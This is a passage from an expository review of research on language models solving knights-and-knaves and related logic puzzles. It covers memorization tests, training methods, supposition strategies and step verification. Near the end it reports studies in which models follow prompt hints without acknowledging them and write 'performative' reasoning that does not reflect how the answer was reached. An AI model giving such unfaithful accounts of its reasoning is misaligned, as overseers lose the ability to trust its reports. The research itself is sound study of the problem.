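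### Have the mistakes changed?

Scholz reproduces in full one of Gemini 1.5 Pro's failures, which looks quite different from those of the small Llama models. The puzzle has doctors who tell the truth and detectives who lie, whom I'll call knights and knaves. Ephram says that Verlie and Lynwood are both knaves. Lynwood says that Verlie and Ephram are both knights. Verlie says that Lynwood is a knight and Ephram is a knave. The only answer is that Ephram is a knight and the other two are knaves, but Gemini got all three wrong.

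Gemini started sensibly by supposing that Ephram is a knave. His remark is then false, so at least one of the others is a knight, and Gemini tried Verlie. If Verlie is a knight, then so is Lynwood. But Lynwood says that Verlie and Ephram are both knights, which is false because the branch supposes that Ephram is a knave. Lynwood therefore can't be a knight, and the branch fails. Gemini instead wrote that Lynwood's remark would be true, and kept the branch.

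Gemini next assumed that Ephram is a knight, which makes Verlie and Lynwood knaves. Lynwood's "and" statement must then be false, and it is, because Verlie is a knave. But Gemini reported a contradiction because the part about Ephram was true, as if both parts of a false "and" statement had to be false. It therefore rejected the right answer and kept a wrong one.

Gemini's second mistake shows the same difficulty with false statements that Llama 3 70B had, even though the prompt gives the rule. The first mistake is more specific to reasoning from suppositions. Gemini set up the branches in good order and followed one almost to the end, but then accepted it without properly checking the last remark.

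Other failures from 2025 and 2026 also seem to come more from failing to complete a long search than from misunderstanding what a lie is. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* describes a model losing track in deep chains of dependent statements. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025), a solution leaves three characters undecided on the grounds that there are "too many variables and not enough constraints". A language model that evaluated the solution wrote that the puzzle did contain enough information to decide all three.

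These are single examples, and nobody in this work has labelled recent models' mistakes on a scale comparable to Mondorf and Plank's 360 solutions. Scholz looked at two wrong solutions per model. The errors of o1-mini and o4-mini, which made the fewest, are the hardest to explain because OpenAI hides their reasoning and shows users only the final response.

### What a nearly perfect score leaves to measure

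A test is saturated when the best models score so close to 100 percent that it no longer distinguishes between them. On a test of 100 puzzles, o1-mini's 98 percent and o4-mini's 99 percent differ by one puzzle. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out occasional errors, since a model that fails 3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of solving all 100. Showing that a model fails less often than that takes more puzzles, which a generator can easily produce.

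A failure is more informative on puzzles that models routinely solve. In Scholz's test, o1-mini solved three-person puzzles almost perfectly, so if a new model solves only 80 percent of them, something specific is probably wrong. A tester can check whether the model misread the rules, reached its token limit or gave its answer in a form the scoring program couldn't read.

Small puzzles are also still useful for studying how to train models. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, from November 2026, uses puzzles with only two characters and calls the task challenging. *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, from September, uses puzzles with two to eight. These experiments test whether a training method improves a particular model, so small puzzles work as long as that model makes mistakes before training, even though the strongest models no longer do.

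Testers can compare the strongest models by effort, measured by the length of their solutions, as well as by accuracy. Two models that both solve every five-person puzzle may write very different amounts to do it, and o4-mini's solutions grew longer with the number of people well before its accuracy fell far. Testers can also break the scores down by the form of the puzzle. A tester could not tell from o4-mini's 97 percent average on the small puzzles that, on larger ones, it would have more trouble with remarks about 12 people than with remarks about 16.

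## Do correct answers come from reasoning or from memory?

A model may solve a puzzle by working out the answer, or because the puzzle and its answer were in its training data. Researchers call it contamination when test questions get into the training data. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes a typical sign of it: GPT-4 did far worse on medium and hard competition problems published after its training data ended than its scores on older problems would suggest. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that developers can hide contamination from the usual detection methods.

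Freshly generated puzzles seem to avoid the problem. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) recommends knights and knaves puzzles for separating "true reasoning ability from memorization," which is a common view. This works best for large puzzles. In set S of TruthQuest, each character in a three-person puzzle can make only nine logically different remarks, so there are at most 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 such puzzles, and many of them don't have exactly one answer.

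A puzzle that is new to a model may still be of a familiar kind. Mohamadi and colleagues built a training set of 80,000 knights and knaves puzzles, and a model trained on it would have had a lot of practice with the form. In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) describe a strategy they call pattern-based reasoning, in which a model recognises a problem as a variant of a familiar template and applies the matching solution. They treat memorization as the extreme case, where the model has already seen the same problem. The shortcuts people use, such as the one for two speakers who make the same assertion, are also templates.

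### Changing a puzzle slightly

A tester can look for remembered answers by changing a puzzle and asking it again. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that a model relying on memory will tend to repeat its old answer when a small edit changes the right one, and may no longer recognise the question when it is paraphrased with the same answer. A model that reasons should answer both versions correctly.

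Xie and colleagues applied this idea to knights and knaves in a 2024 study, revised in 2025. Their puzzle generator can change a puzzle in six ways. Two change the logic, by replacing either a character's whole remark or one basic claim inside it. The program tries up to 2,000 replacements to find one that gives the puzzle a single, different answer. The other four change only the wording. They give the characters unusual names, rename the roles (as saints and sinners, for instance), reorder the remarks, or swap the two roles so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth.

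In one example, Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave." Jacob says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight." The answer is that Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave. Changing "knave" to "knight" in Oliver's remark makes them both knights, as does replacing the whole remark with "If Oliver is a knight then Jacob is a knight."

A model could pass this test without reasoning from suppositions. If Oliver were a knave, Jacob's remark would amount to "I am a knave", which no islander can say. Oliver, who speaks first, is therefore a knight in all three versions, so a model that took the first speaker's statement as true would get every version right. Passing shows that the model didn't just repeat a stored answer, but it doesn't show how the model found the new one.

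### The memorization score

Xie and colleagues combine two measurements into one score. Accuracy is the share of the original puzzles the model solves. The consistency ratio is the share of those it still solves after they are changed.

```
memorization score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)
```

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 puzzles and still solves 50 of those 80 after the change. Its accuracy is 0.80 and its consistency ratio is 50/80, or 0.625. The score is 0.80 × (1 − 0.625) = 0.30, because the model solved 30 of the 100 puzzles at first but not after the change.

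The score can be low because the model reasons well or because it solves almost nothing, so it has to be read together with accuracy. It can also be above zero without any memorization. A model that has never seen the puzzles and has an 80 percent chance of solving any version of any of them would solve about 80 of 100, then fail the changed versions of about 16 of those, for a score of 0.16. If errors are independent like this, the highest expected score is 0.25, for a model that solves half the puzzles. The 0.30 in the example is higher than independent errors would explain.

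### Accuracy before any special training

Xie and colleagues first tested 17 models as their developers had released them. No model except OpenAI's o1 solved more than 70 percent of the two-character puzzles or more than 11 percent of the eight-character ones. They report that o1 solved 86 percent of the puzzles with eight characters and 67 percent of those with 18.

In *Logic-RL*, a different team (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gave the same kind of puzzle to several models, including newer reasoning models. The table shows some of their results, in percent.

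| | 2 characters | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tossing | 25 | 13 | 3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63 | 42 | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 57 | 32 | 11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91 | 73 | 78 | 83 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99 | 98 | 95 | 83 |

The two studies disagree about o1. *Logic-RL* reports that it solved only 51 percent of puzzles with three characters and 20 percent with eight. Different model versions or different limits on answer length might explain the difference. The lower figures are harder to believe because the smaller o1-mini solved 98 percent of Scholz's three-person puzzles, although those used only "and" statements.

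### What models remembered after training on the puzzles

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what is in most models' training data. Xie and colleagues therefore created the conditions for memorization themselves by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, which means training them further on chosen examples. They usually used 1,000 puzzles of a single size. One version of the training included only puzzles and answers, and the other added step-by-step solutions. Llama went through its puzzles up to 50 times and GPT-4o-mini five times.

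GPT-4o-mini solved nearly all of its training puzzles, but it failed many of them after a small change. On eight-character training puzzles, memorization scores reached about 0.5, twice the maximum expected if errors were independent. Changing the logic caused more failures than changing the names or reordering the remarks, which suggests that the models hadn't merely stored the exact wording.

A model could score well with a fragile method that works on some puzzles and fails on others that look much the same. Puzzles left out of the training provide a check, because the model can't have memorized them. With five and eight characters, when the models had solved a puzzle, they were more likely to solve a changed version of it if the original was new than if it came from the training set. One would expect this if they had memorized some of the training puzzles. With three characters, the consistency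 ratios for new and training puzzles were about the same, so the comparison gives no reason to think that memorization caused the failures there.

The comparison between training puzzles and new ones isn't entirely fair. If a model solves only a few of the new eight-character puzzles, those are probably the easy ones, which are likely to stay easy after a small change. The training puzzles it solves include both easy and hard ones, so some of the gap may reflect a difference in difficulty.

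Xie and colleagues also tried to predict which solved training puzzles a model would fail after a change. For three-character puzzles, a classifier that used features such as length and vocabulary scored 0.63 for models trained on answers alone and 0.79 for GPT-4o-mini trained with steps, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers interpret the classifier's predictions as a sign of which puzzles a model remembers and which it reasons about. But length was one of the useful features, and longer puzzles also give a solver more chances to make a mistake.

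### Evidence that the models also learned to reason

The same models improved on puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles of one size generally raised accuracy on both smaller and larger ones. After GPT-4o-mini trained on 10,000 eight-character puzzles with answers but no reasoning steps, it solved 52 percent of new eight-character puzzles, up from almost none, and about 90 percent of those with four or five characters. Llama 3 8B, trained the same way, solved 87 percent of three-character puzzles. Remembered answers can't explain these results, since the puzzles were new and many differed in size from the training puzzles.

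Training on worked solutions usually helped GPT-4o-mini more, but after training on 10,000 such solutions to eight-character puzzles, the model did badly on two-character puzzles. In one failure, it kept repeating that it had found no contradiction and never reached a conclusion.

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues trained models on wrong answers. In each puzzle, they reversed the identities of a random number of characters, from one to all. Llama 3 8B still improved on new puzzles. GPT-4o-mini, trained on five-character puzzles, did not improve when every answer was wrong, and it also became worse on easier puzzles. It improved when at most half the answers were wrong.

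Xie and colleagues suggest that Llama learned from the identities that were still correct. With five characters, however, an average of three out of five were wrong. The answers were more reliable about whether two characters were of the same type, because an answer that reverses both identities still gets this right. They were right about this 60 percent of the time, and a model might have learned from it. Llama also started near zero on some puzzle sizes, below the coin-tossing rate, so part of its gain may have come from learning to state an answer in the expected form. Xie and colleagues reduced this problem by including a solved example in the prompt.

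The researchers also gave 200 true and 200 false statements to a Llama model trained on answers alone. Each statement consisted of a puzzle followed by a claim such as "Oliver is a knight". They then fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to each layer's output. The probe separated true from false statements almost perfectly around the 14th and 15th layers. For puzzles with more characters, it did well only in later layers.

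The near-perfect figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it comes from the same statements used to fit the probe. Each layer of Llama 3 8B produces 4,096 numbers, and with so many numbers and only 400 statements, a classifier can often separate the two groups even if the labels are random. The comparison with the original model is better evidence. The same procedure usually gave less than 90 percent on that model, so fine-tuning seems to have made the difference between true and false statements clearer.

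Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is in the network. The model might not use it when it answers. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to alter the activations the probe reads and see whether the model's answers changed accordingly.

### Do memorization and reasoning grow together?

Xie and colleagues conclude that models learn to reason as they memorize more training puzzles. During training, the memorization score rose, but the models failed a smaller share of their solved puzzles after a change. This is possible because the score is that share multiplied by accuracy. Suppose a model first solves 20 of 100 puzzles and fails 16 of those after a change. Later it solves 90 and fails 50 of those after a change. The share it fails drops from 80 to 56 percent, while the score rises from 0.16 to 0.50. The number of puzzles it solves both before and after the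 change rises from 4 to 40.

The improvement on new puzzles is evidence that memorizing doesn't prevent a model from learning something more general. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found a similar result in small models trained on addition and on simple questions about relationships, with some wrong answers mixed in. The models memorized the wrong answers but kept the mechanism for working out correct ones, and relied on it even when producing the memorized errors.

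It is less clear whether the fine-tuned models learned to reason in the full sense. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned "shortcut rules" that solve only some of the puzzles. Several such rules would work on new puzzles and on puzzles of other sizes, including the rule that a speaker who says "If I am a knight, then…" must be a knight. A model that solves puzzles of sizes it wasn't trained on can't simply be recalling answers, but it could still be using memorized rules like this one.

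Memorization and accuracy on new puzzles do not always rise together. *Logic-RL* trained a version of Qwen 2.5 7B with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers instead of giving it solutions to copy. The model trained on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven characters, and its accuracy on eight-character puzzles rose from 1 percent to 67 percent. For comparison, *Logic-RL* also fine-tuned the model on short correct solutions the model had written itself. Fine-tuning quickly raised the memorization score but improved accuracy on new puzzles only slightly. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy much more, while the memorization score barely rose and sometimes fell. How much a model memorizes therefore seems to depend on how it is trained.

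### When knights lie

Swapping the roles produced the most dramatic result in Xie and colleagues' study. When the puzzle stated that knights always lie and knaves always tell the truth, the fine-tuned models' accuracy fell almost to zero. This gave Llama 3 8B a memorization score of about 0.8. The researchers suspect that the models kept treating knights as truthful because knights are usually good characters. They call the swap "somewhat adversarial" and base their main conclusions on the other changes they made to the puzzles.

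A model could score this low and still be reasoning. A solver who overlooks the new definition and reasons perfectly from the old one can never get such a puzzle right, because it accepts only answers in which the knights have told the truth, and in the correct answer every knight has said something false. A solver who correctly identifies the liars but labels each one "knave" out of habit gets every character wrong. Both solvers have an exact-match accuracy of zero, which on small puzzles is worse than tossing coins.

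Mondorf and Plank found that terminology had no substantial effect on any of the six models they tested. They ran the TruthQuest puzzles with knights and knaves, with truth-tellers and liars, and with two invented words, "jabbas" and "tettes". They had expected the invented words to make the puzzles less familiar, and suggested that they made little difference because the models had probably seen almost none of these puzzles before. Another reason is that all the models except Llama 3 70B were already scoring close to chance, so their scores could not fall much further.

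The two findings are compatible because a model has to override what it has learned about "knight" when knights lie, but has no learned associations to override with "jabba". What it has learned about knights may come from stories about noble knights, as Xie and colleagues suggest, or from fine-tuning, during which the models repeatedly saw puzzles with truthful knights. A tester could check by fine-tuning a model on puzzles in which jabbas tell the truth and then making the jabbas lie. If accuracy collapsed again, fine-tuning alone could explain the collapse.

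New names are becoming a weaker test of memory as training sets become more varied. The puzzles in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* already use several pairs of role names. Mohamadi and colleagues' examples use the names Eurydice, Quillan and Thorsten, all on Xie and colleagues' list of uncommon names.

### New stories and new structures

Gabay and colleagues varied the story and the logical structure separately, using puzzles about what people know. In the classic version, children can see mud on one another's foreheads but not on their own. In one new story, a coach announces that at least one of ten gymnasts has reached the final, and each gymnast can see everyone's result except her own. In the first round, the only finalist you can see says she knows her result. If you were a finalist too, she would have seen another finalist and couldn't have been sure about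 herself, so you are not in the final.

The researchers set the same logical problems in three well-known stories and four new ones. They also made a version in which each person sees only a random selection of the others. A simple formula gives the answer to the standard version, but in the altered one the solver has to keep track of what each person can see and what they could have worked out in earlier rounds.

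Most of the models in the main analysis did well on the standard puzzles, and new stories hardly affected them. Accuracy fell sharply for all of them when the people in a puzzle saw only some of the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a reasoning version of Qwen3 did badly whatever the story. GPT-5 did better with the new stories than the classic ones, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did better with the classic ones. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models' success on the standard puzzles seems to come largely from recognising a familiar structure.

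The drop doesn't show the effect of familiarity alone, though, because the altered puzzles are also harder. Someone who sees everyone else starts with only two possibilities: she is a finalist or she isn't. Someone who sees only half of the others starts with many more. A fairer comparison would need unfamiliar puzzles that take no more work than the familiar ones. GPT-5's better scores with new stories are more informative, since the logic was identical and so only the story could have made the difference.

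Xie and colleagues' changes to the logic do not test for templates in this way, because a changed remark comes from the same generator as the original and the puzzle keeps its familiar form. Mondorf and Plank suggest going further by using characters such as logicians, who always make valid deductions, and politicians, who never do. In a puzzle they take from Johnson-Laird and Byrne, A says that B is either telling the truth or a politician, but not both. B replies that A is lying. C concludes that B is a politician. The question is whether C is a logician.

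If A is telling the truth, B's reply is false, so B must be a politician. If A is lying, B's reply is true, and since A was wrong to say "not both", B is again a politician. C's deduction is valid, so C is a logician. This is the familiar proof by cases, but a memorized rule about knights and knaves would not be enough to answer the question.

### When a famous original gets in the way

The clearest evidence of memory comes from puzzles that are common online. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) took 30 well-known riddles and removed the trick from each. In one of the original riddles, a prisoner will be hanged if he lies and beheaded if he tells the truth, and he must say something that will save him. The traditional answer is "I will be hanged." In the altered version, he goes free if he tells the truth, so any true statement works.

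Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 85 percent on the original riddles and 51 percent on the altered, easier versions. A hundred people did better on the altered versions, averaging 81 percent, compared with 51 percent on the originals. The researchers also gave each model the first 40 percent of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is more direct evidence of memorization than a drop in accuracy alone, because it links the failures to memory of particular riddles. But none of the models was using its extended reasoning mode.

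*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on 97 famous puzzles made trivial by small edits. In the original version of one puzzle, 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons live on an island, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. In the edited version there are 15 purple chameleons, so they can all become maroon if each purple one meets a yellow one. o1 correctly answered "yes" to the edited puzzle, but it adapted the complicated argument from the original and never described these meetings.

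OpenAI's o3 solved 88 percent of the original puzzles and 74 percent of the trivial versions, while DeepSeek R1 fell from 88 to 60 percent. To test whether the easy logic itself was the problem, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles with new settings, such as football fans in place of chameleons. Every model they tested did better on the rewritten puzzles. R1 rose from 67 to 73 percent and o3 from 75 to 80 percent, though o3's gain was only about three puzzles. The improvement across all the models suggests that resemblance to the originals caused some of the errors.

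*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of mistake in 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, where models confidently gave remembered solutions that no longer fitted. Smullyan's puzzles can cause this problem because, unlike randomly generated knights and knaves puzzles, they have famous answers. A tester who uses Smullyan's puzzles should therefore include altered versions and check whether a model's wrong answers match the original solutions.

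## Do models' written solutions show reasoning from suppositions?

Correct answers to new puzzles leave open how a model found them. The obvious place to look is the written solution, since reasoning from a supposition has a recognisable form. When it is complete, the solver does five things:

- adopts a claim without asserting it
- draws consequences from the claim
- notices if those consequences conflict with each other or with something already established
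- drops the claim and whatever depended on it, keeping only what holds without it
- tests the alternative

### Marking real solutions

*Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024) includes a solution that Llama 2 70B wrote to a problem about coloured marbles in a box. The problem has three premises: there is a pink marble if and only if there is an olive one; if there is an olive marble, there is a brown one; and there is either a brown marble or a black one, but not both. The model had to judge whether it follows that there is either a pink marble or a black one, but not both.

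The model's solution began with an explicit supposition, "Okay, let's say there is a pink marble." It correctly derived that there must then be an olive marble and a brown one, and so no black one. It then labeled the conclusion true, although it had shown only that *if* there is a pink marble, there is no black one. It didn't consider the case with no pink marble. A box with only a brown marble satisfies all three premises and contains neither pink nor black, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The solution included the first two things on the list and left out the last two, and there was no contradiction to notice.

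A solution can also do all five and still contain bad reasoning. Mondorf and Plank gave full marks to the TruthQuest solution despite an error. After refuting a supposition and identifying everyone correctly, the model argued again that C is a knight, this time because B is a knave and the two are the same type. They are in fact different types, and if they were the same, C would be a knave, so the two mistakes cancel out and the conclusion about C is still correct.

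The word "assume" in a solution doesn't reliably show reasoning from a supposition. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* prints a nine-line solution to a puzzle with seven characters, and seven of the lines begin with "assume". The first assumes that Harper is a knight. Harper says that David is not a knight, so David must be a knave, and the other identities follow from there. Only the line about Harper is a real supposition, and later lines such as "Assume Mia is a knight" state its consequences. The solution never tests the alternative, which takes only a few steps to rule out. If Harper is a knave, David is a knight, and David says that Alexander is not a knight, so Alexander is a knave. But Alexander says that if David is a knight then Harper is a knave, which would be a true statement, and knaves can't make true statements.

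Models can pick up such phrases by copying. *Warm Up Before You Train* (2025) reports that distillation (training a small model on a larger one's output) raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on knights and knaves puzzles from 19 to 81 percent. The small model clearly learned something useful, but a model trained this way would write like the larger model whether or not it had learned to reason the same way.

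### Supposing as one strategy among several

Supposing is only one way to solve a logic problem. In 2002 the psychologists Van der Henst, Yang and Johnson-Laird asked people to think aloud, with pen and paper, while solving twelve marble problems like the one above. They identified five strategies. Some people drew a diagram of all the possibilities and extended it premise by premise. Some followed a supposition, and others built a chain of "if–then" statements from one end of the conclusion to the other. In the compound strategy, people combined two premises into a new conclusion, combined that with another premise, and so on. A few people joined all the premises into one long statement, which the psychologists called concatenation.

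Mondorf and Plank gave the same twelve problems to five small open models, five times each, and had two students label the strategies in all 300 answers. The students almost always agreed. The table gives each strategy as a percentage of all strategies observed, for people and for three of the models.

| | People | Zephyr 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
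| Supposition | 21 | 55 | 38 | 42 |
| Chain | 25 | 17 | 11 | 47 |
| Compound | 19 | 9 | 38 | 3 |
| Concatenation | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Formal symbols or truth table | 0 | 17 | 9 | 6 |

All five models followed suppositions more often than people did, partly because the people had pen and paper and could draw diagrams. When diagrams are excluded, people's rate of following suppositions rises to about 32 percent, not far below Mistral's 38 percent.

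The difference between a supposition and a chain also depends partly on wording. On a second attempt at the pink marble problem, Llama 2 70B wrote "If there is a pink marble, then there must be an olive marble" and continued in the same way. Under the students' labels, this is a chain and the first attempt used a supposition, but both attempts have the same steps and the same oversight. In logic, a chain of conditionals and a conditional proof establish the same thing.

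The models rarely reasoned validly. The answer to each problem is "true" or "false", and the models got between 40 and 57 percent right, about what guessing would give. Llama 2 70B was right 57 percent of the time but reasoned soundly in only 32 percent of its answers. Llama 2 7B was right 47 percent of the time and never reasoned soundly. When the models followed suppositions, they often stopped after the immediate consequences and declared the question undecidable, or supposed something about a marble that had no bearing on the conclusion. People solved all the problems, though their reasoning was not always correct.

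### Telling a model to suppose

*Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can use a strategy on request. One of its TruthQuest puzzles shows how the strategies differ. A says, "If C is a truth-teller, then B is a liar." B says, "A is a truth-teller if and only if C is a liar." C says, "A is a truth-teller."

A solver who follows suppositions might start by supposing that A is a liar. Then C is a liar too, so the "if" part of A's remark is false and the remark is true, which is a contradiction. A is therefore a truth-teller, and so is C, which makes B a liar. A solver can also combine the statements without supposing anything. C's remark means that A and C are the same type. B says that they are different types, so B is a liar. That makes A's remark true, so A and C are truth-tellers. Both arguments are sound, so a solution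 without a supposition isn't necessarily worse.

The researchers gave all 2,400 puzzles to Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, and to R1-Distill, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek R1's output. One prompt left the strategy open, and four others each defined a strategy and listed its steps. The steps in the supposition prompt were to list the possible claims, suppose one true or false, trace the consequences, and test the alternative if there was a contradiction. For each model, the researchers labelled 100 answers per prompt by hand. The table shows what percentage of answers used each strategy when the prompt specified it and when the prompt left the choice open.

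| | Phi-4, asked | Phi-4, free choice | R1-Distill, asked | R1-Distill, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposition | 99 | 88 | 81 | 64 |
| Chain | 61 | 12 | 53 | 11 |
| Compound | 81 | 12 | 78 | 34 |
| Concatenation | 55 | 17 | 32 | 2 |

The models mostly followed the instructions, but their accuracy hardly changed. Phi-4 solved 47 percent of the puzzles when free to choose its approach, 45 percent when told to follow suppositions, and 49 percent when told to build a chain. R1-Distill scored between 61 and 63 percent with every prompt.

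This doesn't show that supposing is useless. Phi-4 already made suppositions in 88 percent of its answers, so asking for them could have little effect. The labelling criteria were also lenient. An answer counted as following a supposition if it made an assumption and checked whether a statement was consistent with it, and words such as "suppose" were treated as a strong hint. The answer didn't have to drop the assumption or try the alternative. Even the prompt called for the alternative only after a contradiction, so a model that followed it could stop at the first consistent answer.

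Zhang and colleagues see more promise in choosing the right strategy for each puzzle. At least one of the four strategy prompts led to the right answer on 83 percent of the puzzles for Phi-4 and 90 percent for R1-Distill. But four attempts will succeed more often than one even if the strategy makes no difference. If Phi-4 had a 47 percent chance of solving any puzzle on each attempt, at least one of four attempts would succeed 92 percent of the time. The actual figure of 83 percent is lower, presumably because some puzzles are hard for the model whatever the prompt. Showing that the strategies matter would require comparing them with four attempts using the same prompt.

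### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

If final answers are such weak evidence of reasoning, a natural remedy is to check each step. Zhang and colleagues had R1-Distill read the solutions about 100 words at a time and judge whether the reasoning was correct so far, then kept the solution it rated most likely to be correct. This raised R1-Distill's accuracy from 63 to 74 percent but left Phi-4's at 47. Two projects from 2026 instead use logic programs as checkers during training.

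*Rewarding Novel Deductions* gives points for the answer and for deductions that a solver confirms as new. A fully correct answer earns 0.6 points. New deductions can add 0.4 and agreement between the steps and the answer can add 0.3, while contradictions subtract up to 0.15. The points for the steps are halved if the answer is completely wrong. Four models trained on 300 knights and knaves puzzles and then attempted 700 others with two to eight characters. The table gives the percentage solved. The first column shows the better of two versions trained without rewards for the logic of the steps.

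| | Answer rewarded | Steps too, but not new deductions | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 74 | 79 | 85 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 77 | 83 | 89 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 81 | 84 | 89 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77 | 87 | 93 |

Rewarding steps improved the answers, but it is less certain whether it improved the reasoning on these puzzles, because the researchers analysed the steps only for another task, logic-grid puzzles about who lives in which house. On that task, one model's failed solutions contained 0.5 contradictions per 100 steps after training with the full method, compared with 6.8 after training that didn't reward new deductions.

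The penalty for contradictions can apply to inferences from a false supposition as well as to the supposition itself. In the researchers' own worked example, A calls B a knave, B says that A and C are the same type, and C calls A a knight. The researchers suppose that A is a knight and infer that B is a knave, which they call a valid step under that assumption. But B is really a knight, so by their definitions the solver would penalise the formula "B is a knave". A model could avoid the penalty by writing "if A is a knight, then B is a knave", which follows from the puzzle whatever A is. The rewards therefore favour results that hold once the supposition is dropped over steps made under it.

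*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* describes a stricter check called PRoSFI. The model first reasons in ordinary language, then lists its steps in a fixed format. Each step gives a conclusion as a formula, the premises or earlier steps it rests on, and a rule. A theorem prover checks that the conclusion follows from the cited premises or steps. A correct answer earns 1 point if every step passes and 0.3 if any step fails.

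This tests the argument as well as the truth of each line. In the solution with the two cancelling mistakes, "C is a knight" is true, so a solver that checks it only against the puzzle would accept it. A prover would reject it because it does not follow from "B and C are the same type" and "B is a knave".

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on puzzles with three to seven characters, once with PRoSFI and once with rewards only for the answer and its layout. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then judged whether the reasoning was sound. The table gives percentages of all puzzles.

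| | 2 characters | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on answers: correct | 100 | 98 | 94 |
| Trained on answers: correct and sound | 65 | 62 | 48 |
| Trained with PRoSFI: correct | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Trained with PRoSFI: correct and sound | 87 | 90 | 81 |

On puzzles with eight characters, about half of the correct answers from the model trained on answers came with faulty steps. This is the best evidence on these puzzles that a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. The figures depend on a model's judgement of whether the steps were sound, but the researchers checked 20 of its judgements by hand and found them right or slightly too strict.

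A solution can pass every check without containing a supposition. The printed format has no entry for opening one, and the prover can verify a conclusion without one. For example, it would accept "Pinky is a knave" in a single step from Greeny's and Pinky's remarks. Any supposing would be in the ordinary-language part, which the prover doesn't process.

### Does the text show how the model found the answer?

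The model trained on answers solved about 94 percent of the eight-character puzzles, which it could not have done with worthless reasoning. Either most of the flaws in its written solutions were slips that didn't affect the answers, or some of the work that produced the answers doesn't appear in the text.

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. (Mondorf and Plank instead use "unfaithfulness" to mean that a solution contradicts itself.) A model can settle on its answer in some other way and then write a good proof of it, which makes the solution sound but unfaithful. A faulty solution can also be faithful, if it accurately records the model's faulty reasoning.

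Much of the evidence against faithfulness comes from experiments that put a suggested answer in the prompt. The model often follows this hint without mentioning it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study by Cornish and Rogers that gave DeepSeek R1 hints on 445 logical puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6 percent of the harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of the helpful ones. A solver has a reason to discuss a wrong hint, because refuting it can be part of the solution, but may have no reason to mention a right one if it would have found the answer anyway. Still, the asymmetry suggests that a written solution can leave out something that influenced it.

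*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence for and against the faithfulness of models' written reasoning. Models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, which one study calls "performative" reasoning. But two studies from 2025 found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. Written solutions should therefore be more faithful on large puzzles than on small ones, since a model that can solve a three-character puzzle at once has little need to write out its reasoning.

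A model that keeps writing after it has settled on an answer to one of these puzzles may still be reasoning, since it may have another supposition to test. Whether it is depends on whether it would have changed its answer if that supposition had also led to no contradiction. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* points out that most tests judge a whole response and not the function of particular steps, so they can't show this.

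Some existing tests could be adapted to these puzzles. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes three that Lanham and colleagues used in 2023: asking for the answer without the reasoning, inserting mistakes into the reasoning, and paraphrasing it. A tester could change the line that rejects a supposition, so that "Pinky is a knave" becomes "Pinky is a knight", and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same and the rest of the solution doesn't mention the change, the answer probably didn't depend on that line.

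*Position* (2026), a paper on making models more consistent with themselves, describes another test, which is to alter whatever the chain of thought treated as decisive and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Suppose a model writes that Bluey is a knight because Pinky lied in saying "Greeny is a knight and Bluey is a knave." The tester changes the end of Pinky's remark to "Bluey is a knight." Greeny is still a knight and Pinky still a knave, but since Pinky is lying, Bluey must now be a knave. The model will change its answer about Bluey if it used Pinky's lie, but if it simply accepted Bluey's claim "I am a knight", as people tend to, its answer will stay the same even if its written proof was good.

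Some models answer correctly without writing any steps. After training on answers alone, GPT-4o-mini solved about half of the new eight-character puzzles it attempted. It may have followed a supposition in its internal computations, or used one of the methods that avoid suppositions. A model that can solve puzzles without writing steps may still rely on the steps when it does write them, just as someone who can multiply in their head may still rely on paper when they use it.

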